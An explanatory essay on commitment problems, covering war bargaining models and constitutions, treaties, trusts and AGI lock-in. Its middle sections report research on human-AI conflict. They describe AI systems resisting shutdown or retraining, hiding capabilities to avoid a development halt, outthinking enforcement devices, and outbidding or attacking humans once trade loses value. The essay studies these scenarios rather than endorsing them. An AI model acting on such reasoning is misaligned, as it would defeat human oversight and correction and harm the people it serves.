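War destroys lives and property, so two states could usually divide whatever they are fighting over in a way that left both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fight instead. One side may misjudge the other's strength, but Fearon showed that war can also break out when both sides agree about the odds and know exactly what the other wants, if one side is growing stronger and nobody can hold it to its promises.

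### A prize of 1 a year

Two countries dispute a territory that yields 1 a year forever. Each counts a yield one year away at 90% of its value, so the whole territory is worth 10 today. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but the war destroys a fifth of the yield for good, which leaves a territory worth 8.

One country is in decline. It would win a war this year with probability 0.7, but only 0.3 from next year. If it fights now, its expected payoff is 0.7 × 8 = 5.6.

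A peaceful division could beat that. If the declining country received 0.6 every year, its share would be worth 6. The rising country's 0.4 a year would be worth 4, more than the 2.4 it can expect from a war now. But next year the rising country could expect 5.6 from a war, so it would no longer settle for 4. It would cut the declining country's share to 0.24 a year, worth 2.4, the same as the declining country could then get by fighting.

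To prevent a war, the rising country can give up all of this year's yield. The declining country would then get 1 now and 2.4 next year, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 3.16 today. It can get 5.6 by fighting, so it attacks.

If its chance of winning is *p* now and *q* from next year, it attacks when 8*p* is greater than 1 + 7.2*q*, or equivalently when

(*p* − 0.9*q*) × 0.8 > 0.1.

| Chance of winning from next year | Value of fighting now, at 0.7 | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
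|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 5.6 | 5.68 | Peace |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 5.32 | War |
| 0.3 | 5.6 | 3.16 | War |

The speed of the decline matters more than its direction. If the declining country's chance of winning fell from 0.7 to 0.3 in eight yearly steps of 0.05, there would be no war. The rising country could keep the peace by handing over 0.92 of the yield in the first year and a little less each year after.

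Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a more general condition. Bargaining breaks down if one side's power grows from one period to the next by more than the two sides together would save by not fighting. Powell measures a side's power by what it could get from a war. In the example, the rising country's power goes from 2.4 this year to 5.6 next year, which is worth 5.04 today. That rise of 2.64 is more than the 2 a war would destroy, so the declining country would attack even if it could dictate next year's terms and keep everything that peace saved. But on those terms, a fall to 0.4 would not cause a war.

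### Fear of the later peace

According to Fearon, the declining country in this example fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects an attack later.

Fearon's main illustration is 1914, when German leaders were worried about the growth of Russia's army. A stronger Russia could have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans without attacking anyone, and this might have broken up Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint there, to remove the reason for a preventive attack. But Austria-Hungary could not have enforced the promise after Russia had grown stronger, so it was not worth proposing. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but didn't produce the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

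A concession can also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Powell's analysis suggests that most concessions are less dangerous, because a series of small ones changes the odds of winning a war gradually. Conceding something like a mountain pass is dangerous because it changes the odds all at once. If war destroys 20% of the prize, war is certain only if a single concession moves the odds by at least 25 percentage points.

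A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving away part of its new strength. In European balance-of-power politics, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, and sometimes did. Suppose the rising country in the example could limit its growth so that its rival's chance fell only to 0.65. Like Schelling's house buyer, it would gain by giving up an option, because it would avoid the war and could expect about 4.4, compared with 2.4 from fighting.

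Powell also describes a conflict that needs no shift in power. Suppose two very patient countries have to spend 30% of their combined resources every year on deterring each other. If a war would destroy only 20%, at least one of them would do better to attack and save the cost of defence. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A commitment that someone has to enforce forever may therefore fail because enforcing it costs too much, even if enforcement would work.

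### Humans as the declining party

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) applies similar reasoning to humans and AI, with humans as the declining side. Some economists and heads of AI companies hope that humans and AI will keep needing each other, so that both gain from cooperation whatever the AI wants. Mohseni asks when trade alone would leave humans at least as well off as they were before AI.

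In the model, humans get a share *x* of one unit of resources and an AI gets the rest. The AI produces κ for each unit it holds, provided humans get at least *x̄*, the share that keeps their labour and institutions going. Otherwise it produces only θκ. The number θ measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can produce nothing without humans to 1 if it doesn't need them.

An AI that cares only about its own output compares κ(1 − *x*), which it gets by cooperating, with κθ, which it gets alone. It gains from cooperating only if the human share is below 1 − θ. Let *x*<sub>h</sub> be the share that makes humans exactly as well off as before. Trade can then leave both sides better off only if

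θ < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*<sub>h</sub>).

The AI's capability, κ, cancels out. A far more capable AI can still be worth trading with if it depends on humans, but Mohseni assumes that an AI's independence from humans will rise with its capability.

In a numerical example, Mohseni measures human wellbeing as 1 − *e*<sup>−*sx*</sup>, where *x* is the share of resources humans hold and *s* is how productive those resources are. Before AI, humans held all the resources and *s* was 1, so their wellbeing was about 0.63. If AI raises *s* to 3, humans need only a third of the resources to reach the same level. With *x̄* at 5%, θ has to be below two thirds.

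Suppose θ is 0.5 and humans get 40%. Their wellbeing rises to about 0.70, and the AI produces 0.6κ instead of 0.5κ. If θ then rises to 0.8, the AI will give up at most 20%. Human wellbeing falls to about 0.45, well below where it started, even though the AI has not broken an agreement or started a war.

When the condition holds, a good bargain exists, but the parties may still reach a worse one, because bargaining protects each side only from ending up worse off than if the talks failed. If failed talks would leave humans with half their earlier wellbeing, an AI that can dictate terms needs to offer them only that half, even while it still depends on them. The condition held in 62% of the 16,384 combinations of assumptions Mohseni tested, but humans came out ahead through trade alone in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not forecasts.

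Humans could also keep some leverage by being able to do damage. If the AI needed nothing from them and they needed a third of the resources, they would have to be able to destroy more than a third of what it could produce. Damage worth 50 would be enough against an AI that could produce 100, but not against one that could produce 1,000. Similarly, a builder who becomes rich may no longer care about losing his deposit.

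Divided humans have less leverage than united ones. If several identical groups can each supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until the supplier gets no more than it would have without a deal. The AI might then depend heavily on people while giving them very little in return. A small group that controls the supply of computer chips could do well for much longer, but everyone else would depend on how that group treated them.

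### Stopping while it is still possible

In Mohseni's model, humans can halt the development of a more independent AI, and halting takes the place of war in Fearon's model. Humans halt development if they expect the later bargain to be worse than today's. Both sides can lose as a result, because continuing might produce enough for everyone to gain if the AI could promise humans a fair share.

An AI that cares enough about human wellbeing would make the promise unnecessary, but caring somewhat may not help. Mohseni gives an example covering many possible levels of later independence and bargaining power. If the AI doesn't care about humans at all, humans stop in 65% of these cases, even though both sides could have done better. If it gives human wellbeing a weight of 0.8 out of 1, the figure rises to 86%, because humans are already doing so well that they have more to lose by continuing. These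 wasteful halts disappear only once the weight passes about 0.995.

A commitment device could also solve the problem if it held the AI to its promise of a later share. Mohseni observes that the device would have to bind a party that may later be able to "outthink the enforcement". The Airlock has this weakness too. Humans would have to negotiate the terms of any device, and they will get better terms while they can still refuse to go on.

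They would also need to know when to stop. An AI has a reason to hide its ability if showing it would lead to a halt, as with other triggers based on capability tests. This is true even of an AI that shares human goals, because it might still want to continue its work. Mohseni therefore advises against making a halt depend on capability alone.

The model treats all AI systems as a single party for most purposes. Its pessimistic result comes largely from Mohseni's assumptions about the future. Mohseni acknowledges that θ may never get close to 1 if new tasks keep appearing that only humans can do. In that case, the formula gives a more hopeful result.

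### Trade, law and indifference

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that humans and capable AI systems could become trapped in a conflict neither wants, and that current law makes this more likely. An AI system is its developer's property, and a developer who finds it has the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it. The system can't pursue its goals if that happens, so it has a reason to resist, which gives people more reason to act against it. Each side does best by trying to disable the other, whatever the other does, though both would prefer peace.

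Threatening to punish the system would add little deterrence, because it already expects people to switch it off. A law against switching it off would not be credible, since people could repeal the law when it became inconvenient. If the two sides signed a contract not to destroy each other, the side that was destroyed could not sue for the breach.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. An AI might develop a cancer treatment in return for computing power that it could use for its own goals. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce and leaves both sides better off. A long series of deals would give both sides something to lose by fighting.

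Repeated dealing supports a promise only while the future deals are worth more than betrayal. For example, suppose trade with humans is worth 1 a year to an AI that discounts the future as the two countries did. Peace is then worth 10 to it, so it would not attack to seize something worth 6. But if AI systems learn to do most of what humans were selling and the trade falls to 0.5 a year, peace is worth only 5, and the AI gains more by attacking.

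Salib and Goldstein expect trade between humans and AIs to remain valuable for longer than many people think. Even an AI that is better than humans at everything may gain by leaving some tasks to them and using its own time for something more valuable. Mohseni replies that this isn't enough, because what humans add must be worth more than the resources they need to live as well as before. Salib and Goldstein leave out the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans" (quoted in Mohseni). Their proposal seems most useful before such systems exist, when a court can still enforce a judgment against either side.

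The economist Robin Hanson offered a reason why robots and humans might live in peace even if humans had nothing to sell. *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retired person has few skills to offer and mainly needs a country whose people obey the law and respect property. Hanson thought a mutually acceptable law mattered more than whether the robots shared human values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he recalled his advice to use the same or similar institutions to keep the peace among robots, among humans, and between the two groups.

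If AI systems needed property law to deal with one another, robbing humans might weaken a law they relied on. However, they might be able to exclude humans from its protection without endangering their own, as many human societies have done to slaves and foreigners. The blog post *Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests that, at first glance, a powerful AI would take a person's property whenever the property was worth more than the cost of stealing it plus anything the person might produce with it. Its author had expected law to protect people only while AI was about as weak as they are, but came to partly agree with Hanson.

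Mohseni answers that somebody still has to enforce the law. If the enforcer is another AI, humans depend on that AI caring about them. If the AI obeys the law because of an internal constraint, its developers have already solved much of the problem of giving it acceptable goals.

Mohseni attributes to Barnett (2024) the argument that an AI that doesn't need humans has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts that people would keep what they had if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything of theirs. An AI with limited goals might be in that position, but one with unlimited goals would still want land, energy and materials, and it could outbid people for them without violence. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half, without any conflict, after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

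### How a state might promise restraint

The commitment problem may also arise between states long before any AI is independent. Other governments might fear that powerful AI would let the United States dominate them permanently, and might attack first to prevent it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) looked for ways the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other states' survival. The fear alone could cause a war, though it isn't clear that AI could give any country such an advantage.

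A government can try to show that it is sincere by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds.

| Kind of cost | Example | Does it give the government a reason to keep its promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now, whatever happens later | Mobilising troops | No |
| Paid later, whatever happens | Maintaining a base abroad | No |
| Paid only if the promise is broken | Loss of reputation after a public pledge | Yes, if the loss is at least as large as the gain from breaking it |
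| Paid now, and recovered if the promise is kept | Assets held by a third party | Yes, on the same condition |

Observers can't even tell which governments are sincere from the losses in the first two rows. Suppose each side would lose 10 in a preventive war, and an aggressive government would gain 100 by dominating its rival later. A peaceful government would accept a loss of up to 10 to prevent the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 110, because it also wants to keep its chance of domination, so it would accept any loss that a peaceful government would.

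Reputation is a better guarantee of promises in ordinary politics than it would be if one state dominated all the others, because that state might no longer care what they thought of it. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival.

Placing assets in the hands of a third party creates a material penalty for breaking a promise. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. This arrangement also needs no date for returning the deposit, after which the promise would no longer bind. But the deposit would have to be worth at least 100 in the example, and a sum that seems enormous today might seem small after AI had made the United States much richer. A dominant United States might also be able to take the chips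 back by force, unless the host could destroy them first.

The government's intentions may change too. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the United States dominated it and 10 if it fought a war now. It will accept the risk of domination instead of fighting only if it thinks a restrained American government has at most a 10% chance of turning aggressive. An election could change that chance by more than 10 percentage points.

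### Giving up the ability to attack

The United States could instead try to make domination impossible, for example by building AI systems that lack the necessary abilities or refuse to use them. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. If it worked and rivals could verify it, they would have no reason to fear the systems it covered.

Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. A rival would also have to check that no secret system existed, which might mean tracking much of the computing power in the United States. And an AI that only did research could still help invent a weapon that worked without it.

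Successors raise the tiling problem again. An AI that refuses to help with an attack might still help build a new AI that doesn't refuse. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could agree to work only on successors that keep the guarantee. They expect this to be extremely hard to achieve, and dangerous if it succeeds, because people might then be unable to correct a mistake in the principles they had locked in.

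They also consider weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. Such a weapon has to detect whether an attack has happened, but its owner might fake one in order to use it, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. A weapon that switches itself off over certain territory only has to detect its location, which is easier.

Another possibility is an automatic penalty, such as cutting the power to important military data centres if the United States strikes first. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a participant's report of a serious breach would similarly restore United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Automatic penalties make it harder for a powerful state to block its own punishment, but a false alarm could be disastrous.

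Patell and Guest call these weapons and penalties speculative and far outside normal policy. They also list steps a government could take sooner, such as requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave. None of these steps would be enough alone, but several together might help.

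Patell and Guest think it will be very difficult to reassure a rival that is certain the United States will gain overwhelming power and use it. Real governments are less certain, so partial reassurance may be enough. Suppose a rival sees a 40% chance that AI makes domination possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then achieve it, and a 60% chance that the United States would then use its power. The chance of all three is 12%. If the rival would lose 100 in that case and 10 in a preventive war, its expected loss from waiting is 12, so war looks worthwhile. If a few credible measures lowered the chance that the United States would use its power to 40%, the expected loss from waiting would fall to 8, and the rival would do better to wait.

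The promise may not have to last forever. A rival that expects to catch up in ten years needs protection only until then. The United States could leave its deposit with the third party for ten years after gaining its lead, and the two governments could use that time to negotiate something more permanent.

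## Constitutions, treaties and trusts over decades and centuries

Constitutions, treaties and charitable trusts are often meant to bind people who have not yet been born and will never have agreed to the terms, whereas a ten-year deposit mostly binds people who are already alive. Some of these plans are now old enough that we can see how they turned out.

### Jefferson and Madison

In September 1789, months after the American constitution took effect, Jefferson argued in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* that one generation has no right to bind another. He wrote that the earth "belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it while they live but may not leave it burdened with their debts.

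Jefferson calculated how long a law could last. Using a French table of ages at death and assuming constant births, he worked out that half the adults alive on any day would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. After about 19 years, most of the people who could have consented to a law would be dead, so he concluded that every constitution, law and public debt naturally expires then.

Jefferson illustrated this with a loan. Suppose one generation of French people borrows money from the bankers of Genoa and spends it on food and drink. The terms are no interest for 19 years, then 12⅝% a year forever. Jefferson thought the next generation would owe nothing.

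Jefferson said that the power of the living to repeal laws they dislike is not equivalent to having laws expire by default, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can stop a majority from getting its way. With default expiry, a law's supporters have to overcome those obstacles to renew it, whereas otherwise its opponents have to overcome them to repeal it.

Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790) that the dead also leave benefits. A generation may borrow to repel an invader, and its grandchildren gain from the victory. He thought later generations could fairly inherit such a debt if it did not exceed the benefit they had received.

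Madison also warned that if property laws lapsed every 19 years, property would lose value as the date approached, and people would fight over what should replace the laws. He thought a constitution with an expiry date would encourage factions, might leave the country without a government, and would never gain the respect that comes with age. He preferred to assume that people accept the existing laws unless they object. He pointed out that majority rule depends on this assumption, since young people never vote on whether majorities may bind them.

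Madison's answer about debts seems right, and it gives planners a usable test. His appeal to silent consent is weaker, because Jefferson had already explained why people who object may be unable to change anything.

### Binding other people

The social theorist Jon Elster once suggested that some democratic institutions let a society bind itself, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he largely gave up this view of constitutions. He credits his change of mind to a remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip that political actors try to restrict only others, never themselves. Elster considers this too stark, but closer to the truth than his old view.

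Elster's *Ulises revisitado* gives an example from the French Revolution. In 1789 Louis XVI twice moved troops in ways that threatened the assembly that was writing a constitution. The assembly's constitution of 1791 therefore barred him from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. The king had no part in making this rule.

A majority can also bind its successors. Suppose 51% of the delegates at a convention want strong property protections but expect to be outnumbered once poorer people can vote. They can write the protections into the constitution and require a two-thirds vote to remove them. The delegates are restraining other people rather than their own future wishes, so time inconsistency does not justify this rule.

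The Hungarian assembly genuinely bound itself in 1989–90 when it created a court with the power to strike down parliament's own laws. But Elster points out that a society usually has nobody outside it to enforce its commitments. A man who inherits a fortune can buy a certificate that his bank will not cash for a year, while a country can make a similar arrangement only with a body such as the International Monetary Fund. Even a clause that forbids its own amendment cannot stop people from overthrowing the constitution.

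Levinson (2011) raises a related difficulty. Scholars often say that a constitution binds politicians because courts enforce it, or because power is divided among several institutions. But they still have to explain why politicians leave the courts and those institutions alone.

### How long national constitutions last

National constitutions have on average lasted about as long as Jefferson recommended. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, collected the histories of 792 constitutional systems in independent states since 1789. They counted a constitution as ended if a country suspended it or replaced it without following its own amendment procedure. The average lifespan was 17 years. Half had ended by age 18, and only 19% reached 50. The average was 32 years in Western Europe and about 10 in Africa.

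A later count in *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) gives similar results, with an average lifespan of 19 years and only 14 of more than 900 constitutions having lasted 100 years. *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (Elkins) reports that the risk of replacement peaks when a constitution is about 15 years old and then slowly falls.

Elkins and colleagues think that most constitutions end because a leader wants more power than the text allows. If the leader can get an amendment, the constitution stays in force, but otherwise he may discard it. In 1937 President Getúlio Vargas of Brazil threw out a three-year-old constitution that would have prevented his re-election. In the 1990s and early 2000s, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia got similar limits lifted by amendment, and those constitutions remained in force.

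Elkins and colleagues estimated how various features and events changed a constitution's risk of ending in a given year, holding other factors constant.

| Feature or event | Estimated change in yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Easiest amendment procedure, compared with the hardest | −95% |
| Longest text, compared with the shortest | −74% |
| A court can review laws against the constitution | −43% |
| Defeat in war | +52% |
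| A coup in that year or the two before | +121% |

Constitutions that were one standard deviation easier to amend than average had an estimated 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for those one standard deviation harder to amend. Public involvement also seemed to help, though the evidence is weaker. Constitutions approved by a referendum or an elected convention lasted longer in democracies but not in dictatorships, where such votes confer little legitimacy.

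Elkins and colleagues had expected detailed texts to be brittle, so the result for length surprised them. Ginsburg and Melton suggested that negotiators who can agree on details must already trust each other, and that specific promises give powerful groups a reason to defend the text. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the finding. Versteeg and Zackin observe that many constitutions, including those of American states, combine detail with flexibility instead of entrenching broad principles.

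Researchers also disagree about whether formal amendment rules affect how often constitutions change. Ginsburg and Melton, in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), found that a country's habits, measured by the amendment rate under its previous constitution, are a better predictor than the formal rule. Tsebelis, in *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, replies that strict rules do reduce amendments in a sample of 103 democracies. He argues that amendment rates vary widely among countries with easy rules because those rules permit change without requiring it. The dispute matters to people drafting a constitution because they can choose its amendment rule but not their country's habits.

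The American constitution has lasted since 1789 without most of the features that predict a long life. *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) compares it to Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122 despite smoking past 110, and regards Norway's constitution of 1814 as a better model. Norwegians have made 316 amendments to it, in 67 different years. These amendments changed the original rules, which let only property owners and civil servants vote, barred Jews from the country and had the king govern.

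So a document can last for two centuries without binding anybody to most of its original terms. Norway kept mainly the amendment procedure, which requires two-thirds of parliament to approve a change proposed before the last election.

### Citizens as enforcers

Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* offers an answer to Levinson's puzzle. Officials respect limits when it is in their interest to do so, and it will be if citizens are ready to act together against a breach. The difficulty is that citizens have to coordinate their response.

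Suppose a ruler wants to seize land from two regions, which would cost each of them 3. If both resist, he gives up, and each loses only 1 in trouble and expense. If one resists alone, it fails and loses 4. If neither resists, each loses 3. Let *p* be the probability that the other region will resist. A region does better by resisting if

−1 × *p* − 4 × (1 − *p*) > −3,

which is true when *p* is above one third. Both regions may therefore hate the seizure and still submit, because each expects the other to do so.

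A written constitution can raise *p* by making it clear to everybody what counts as a breach. If it limits presidents to one term, everyone can see when a president has stayed too long and knows that the others can see it too. A ruler who expects joint resistance won't try to stay, which makes the constitution self-enforcing. No president has served a second term under Mexico's constitution of 1917, which Elkins and colleagues attribute largely to how widely people respected it.

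The ruler can make coordination harder by robbing one region and giving part of the proceeds to the other. The favoured region then has to give up its share to defend its neighbour. It has a selfish reason to do so only if it fears being robbed next and will want help in return.

The stakes also have to be low enough for the losers to accept defeat. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) makes this a condition of stability, for ordinary citizens and powerful groups alike. If losing an election could cost a group everything it has, the group may prefer to fight while it can, as a country might when it is about to lose power to a rival. *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (Mittal and Weingast, 2013) concludes that the American constitution was self-enforcing by about 1800 except on slavery, which repeatedly caused crises.

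The drafters need to state a limit that people will later recognise, but they don't need to predict what a future ruler will attempt. A term limit works well, whereas a rule that the president may use emergency powers "when necessary" works badly because citizens will disagree about what was necessary, especially in an emergency that nobody had imagined.

### Treaties with a way out

Governments that sign a treaty have no common ruler either, and they often include terms for leaving or changing it. An escape clause lets a country suspend an obligation temporarily, and a withdrawal clause lets it leave the treaty, usually after giving notice. Other treaties expire on a set date unless the parties renew or renegotiate them.

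The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied these provisions in a random sample of agreements from the United Nations treaty collection, covering security, economics, the environment and human rights. She found that governments were more likely to limit a treaty's duration when they were more uncertain about its future benefits, and when they were more averse to risk.

Under a hypothetical fishing treaty, a country has equal odds of gaining 4 units a year or losing 6, and nobody will know which until the treaty has run for ten years. If the treaty lasts 50 years with no exit, the country expects to lose an average of 1 a year and refuses to sign. If the treaty expires after ten years unless renewed, the country still expects to lose 10 over the first decade, but it has a 50% chance of renewing and gaining 160 over the next forty years. Its expected gain over the 50 years is therefore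 70.

Koremenos added that an expiry date is less useful if the parties can't tell how the treaty is working. If fish stocks rise and fall mostly with the weather, the parties may learn very little from ten years of catches.

Her main example was the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970. Countries such as West Germany and Italy were wary of permanently giving up nuclear weapons before they knew how the treaty would affect their security and their nuclear industries. The parties agreed to a 25-year term, followed by a conference to decide what to do next. In 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely.

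That treaty also lets a country withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Such a clause weakens the commitment when it matters most, but some governments would not have signed without one.

### Franklin's two hundred years

Jefferson's letter also questioned gifts made in perpetuity to churches, hospitals and colleges. Benjamin Franklin had added a 200-year plan to his will a few months before Jefferson wrote the letter.

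Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5% interest to married tradesmen under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship and could find two respectable citizens to guarantee the loan. Each could borrow between £15 and £60 and would repay a tenth of it every year. Franklin had started out as a printer with the help of such a loan.

He calculated that each fund would grow to £131,000 in a hundred years, since 1.05<sup>100</sup> is about 131. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century. By the end, he expected each fund to hold £4,061,000, which the city and its state would divide.

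The plan required steady lending at 5% for two centuries, and a slightly lower rate would leave far less money. At 4%, £1,000 grows to only about £50,500 in a hundred years. Boston's and Philadelphia's funds each began with the equivalent of roughly $4,400. After the first century, Boston's held about $390,000, having grown by about 4.6% a year, and Philadelphia's held about $90,000, having grown by about 3% a year.

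Part of the trouble was a shortage of suitable borrowers. Factories were replacing the workshops where young men had apprenticed, and fewer young men were setting up their own businesses. Boston's managers increasingly invested the money instead of lending it to tradesmen. In the twentieth century, Philadelphia used its fund largely for home mortgages.

The public works changed too. Franklin had suggested that Philadelphia pipe in water from a nearby creek, but by the 1890s the city had long had waterworks. Its share of the first payment helped build a science museum, and Boston founded a technical school. When the trusts ended in 1990, Boston's held nearly $5 million and Philadelphia's more than $2 million.

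Franklin's money lasted the full term, but his forecast and most of his detailed instructions did not. He admitted in his will that he might be flattering himself in expecting the plan to run so long without interruption. It probably helped that his broader aim, to benefit the two cities and young people starting out in them, still made sense after the original borrowers had disappeared.

### The law's limits on the dead

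A private family could not normally have used a plan like Franklin's. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities in English and American law, a gift is void unless it is certain from the start that who receives it will be settled no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the gift took effect.

Suppose a man leaves his house to his son for life, and then to the son's first child to reach 21. The gift is valid, because any child of the son who reaches 21 will do so within 21 years of the son's death (the law allows extra time for a pregnancy). If the man changes the age to 30, and no grandchild has reached it yet, the traditional rule cancels the gift to the grandchild. The son might have a baby and die the next year, and nobody would then know for almost 30 years whether that child would inherit.

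The rule lets people provide for roughly the next two generations, whom they may know something about, and then leaves decisions about the property to whoever owns it. England and Wales have weakened the rule by adopting a fixed period of 125 years for new trusts, and several American states have abolished it or greatly extended the limit, partly to attract business from wealthy families.

Charitable trusts can last indefinitely, so the law needs a way to deal with purposes that become outdated. Under a doctrine called cy-près (French for "as near as possible"), a court can redirect the money to a similar purpose if the original one has become impossible or illegal. Francis Jackson, an abolitionist who died in 1861, left money to persuade the public to end slavery. After the United States abolished slavery in 1865, a Massachusetts court redirected the fund to help people who had been freed.

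The founder doesn't have to foresee abolition, because the court only has to identify the broader aim behind the gift, much as a judge might fill a gap in the homeowner's contract. This works well when the aim is clear, but it gives discretion to judges whom the founder never chose.

Judges have often used that discretion cautiously. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth roughly $10 million to benefit Marin County, a wealthy area near San Francisco. A takeover soon raised their value to more than $250 million. The foundation that managed the money asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby, where it could do more good. In 1986 a court refused, because helping Marin County was still possible. The decision upheld Buck's instructions, though she might have written different ones if she had expected so much money.

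### Institutions that never drift

Constitutions, treaties and trusts change partly because new people take charge of them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that institutions could avoid this kind of change by using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work of running them at least as well as people can. They concluded that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any set of aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They did not claim that anyone should build such an institution.

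Their argument has four main steps.

1. Digital storage can preserve a detailed statement of the founders' aims without errors, because machines can keep many copies and compare them.
2. AI systems can also preserve an understanding of those aims. Software can be copied exactly, so the same mind that interpreted the rules in the first year could interpret them in the millionth.
3. AI systems that share the aims can do the work of officials, soldiers and police, so the institution does not depend on people who might rebel or lose interest.
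4. If the institution controls enough of the world's economic and military power, or has the agreement of those who do, no outsider can overthrow it.

Suppose each copy of a record has a 1% chance of damage in any year, independently of the others, and machines restore every copy each year to match the majority. With three copies, a majority will be damaged in about three years out of 10,000. With 21 copies, the chance that a majority will be damaged in the same year, even once in a million years, is about one in 30 billion. Comparing copies of an AI's judgments could likewise stop small errors from accumulating.

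However, comparing copies won't reveal a fault they all share. If the original system misinterpreted what its founders wanted, every copy will too. The plan therefore requires developers to give the AI the intended aims at the start, which they cannot yet do reliably. The AI may also need to learn to cope with a changing world, and learning could change how it interprets its aims. The institution could test each updated version against the stored original, but the original might not give sensible answers about events unlike any in its training data.

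The last step may be the hardest. Rival powers would have to agree on the aims, or one of them would have to dominate the rest. Each would have reason to fear losing its influence permanently, and the commitment problems that can lead to war would be at their most severe. These obstacles would make such an institution hard to establish, but they offer little reassurance about how it would end if it were established.

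If the plan worked, it would answer Levinson's question, because the enforcers would want to keep the rules. It would also remove the need for citizens to enforce them, as they do in Weingast's account. Rulers have usually needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, which has given ordinary people some power to resist a breach. A government of loyal machines could keep its constitution without their help, even if the constitution was bad and they opposed it.

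If Norway's founders had been able to enforce their 1814 constitution perfectly and for ever, the country would still exclude Jews and deny most people the vote. Many of the founders presumably thought those rules were right, so asking them to choose their principles more carefully might not have prevented these mistakes.

Founders could instead make only the procedure for change permanent, but any mistake in the procedure would then be permanent too. They could also adopt Jefferson's remedy and have the institution's machines shut it down after 19 years unless the people then alive chose to renew it. That would limit the damage from a mistake, provided that the machines followed the expiry date as reliably as their other instructions and left people free to choose.
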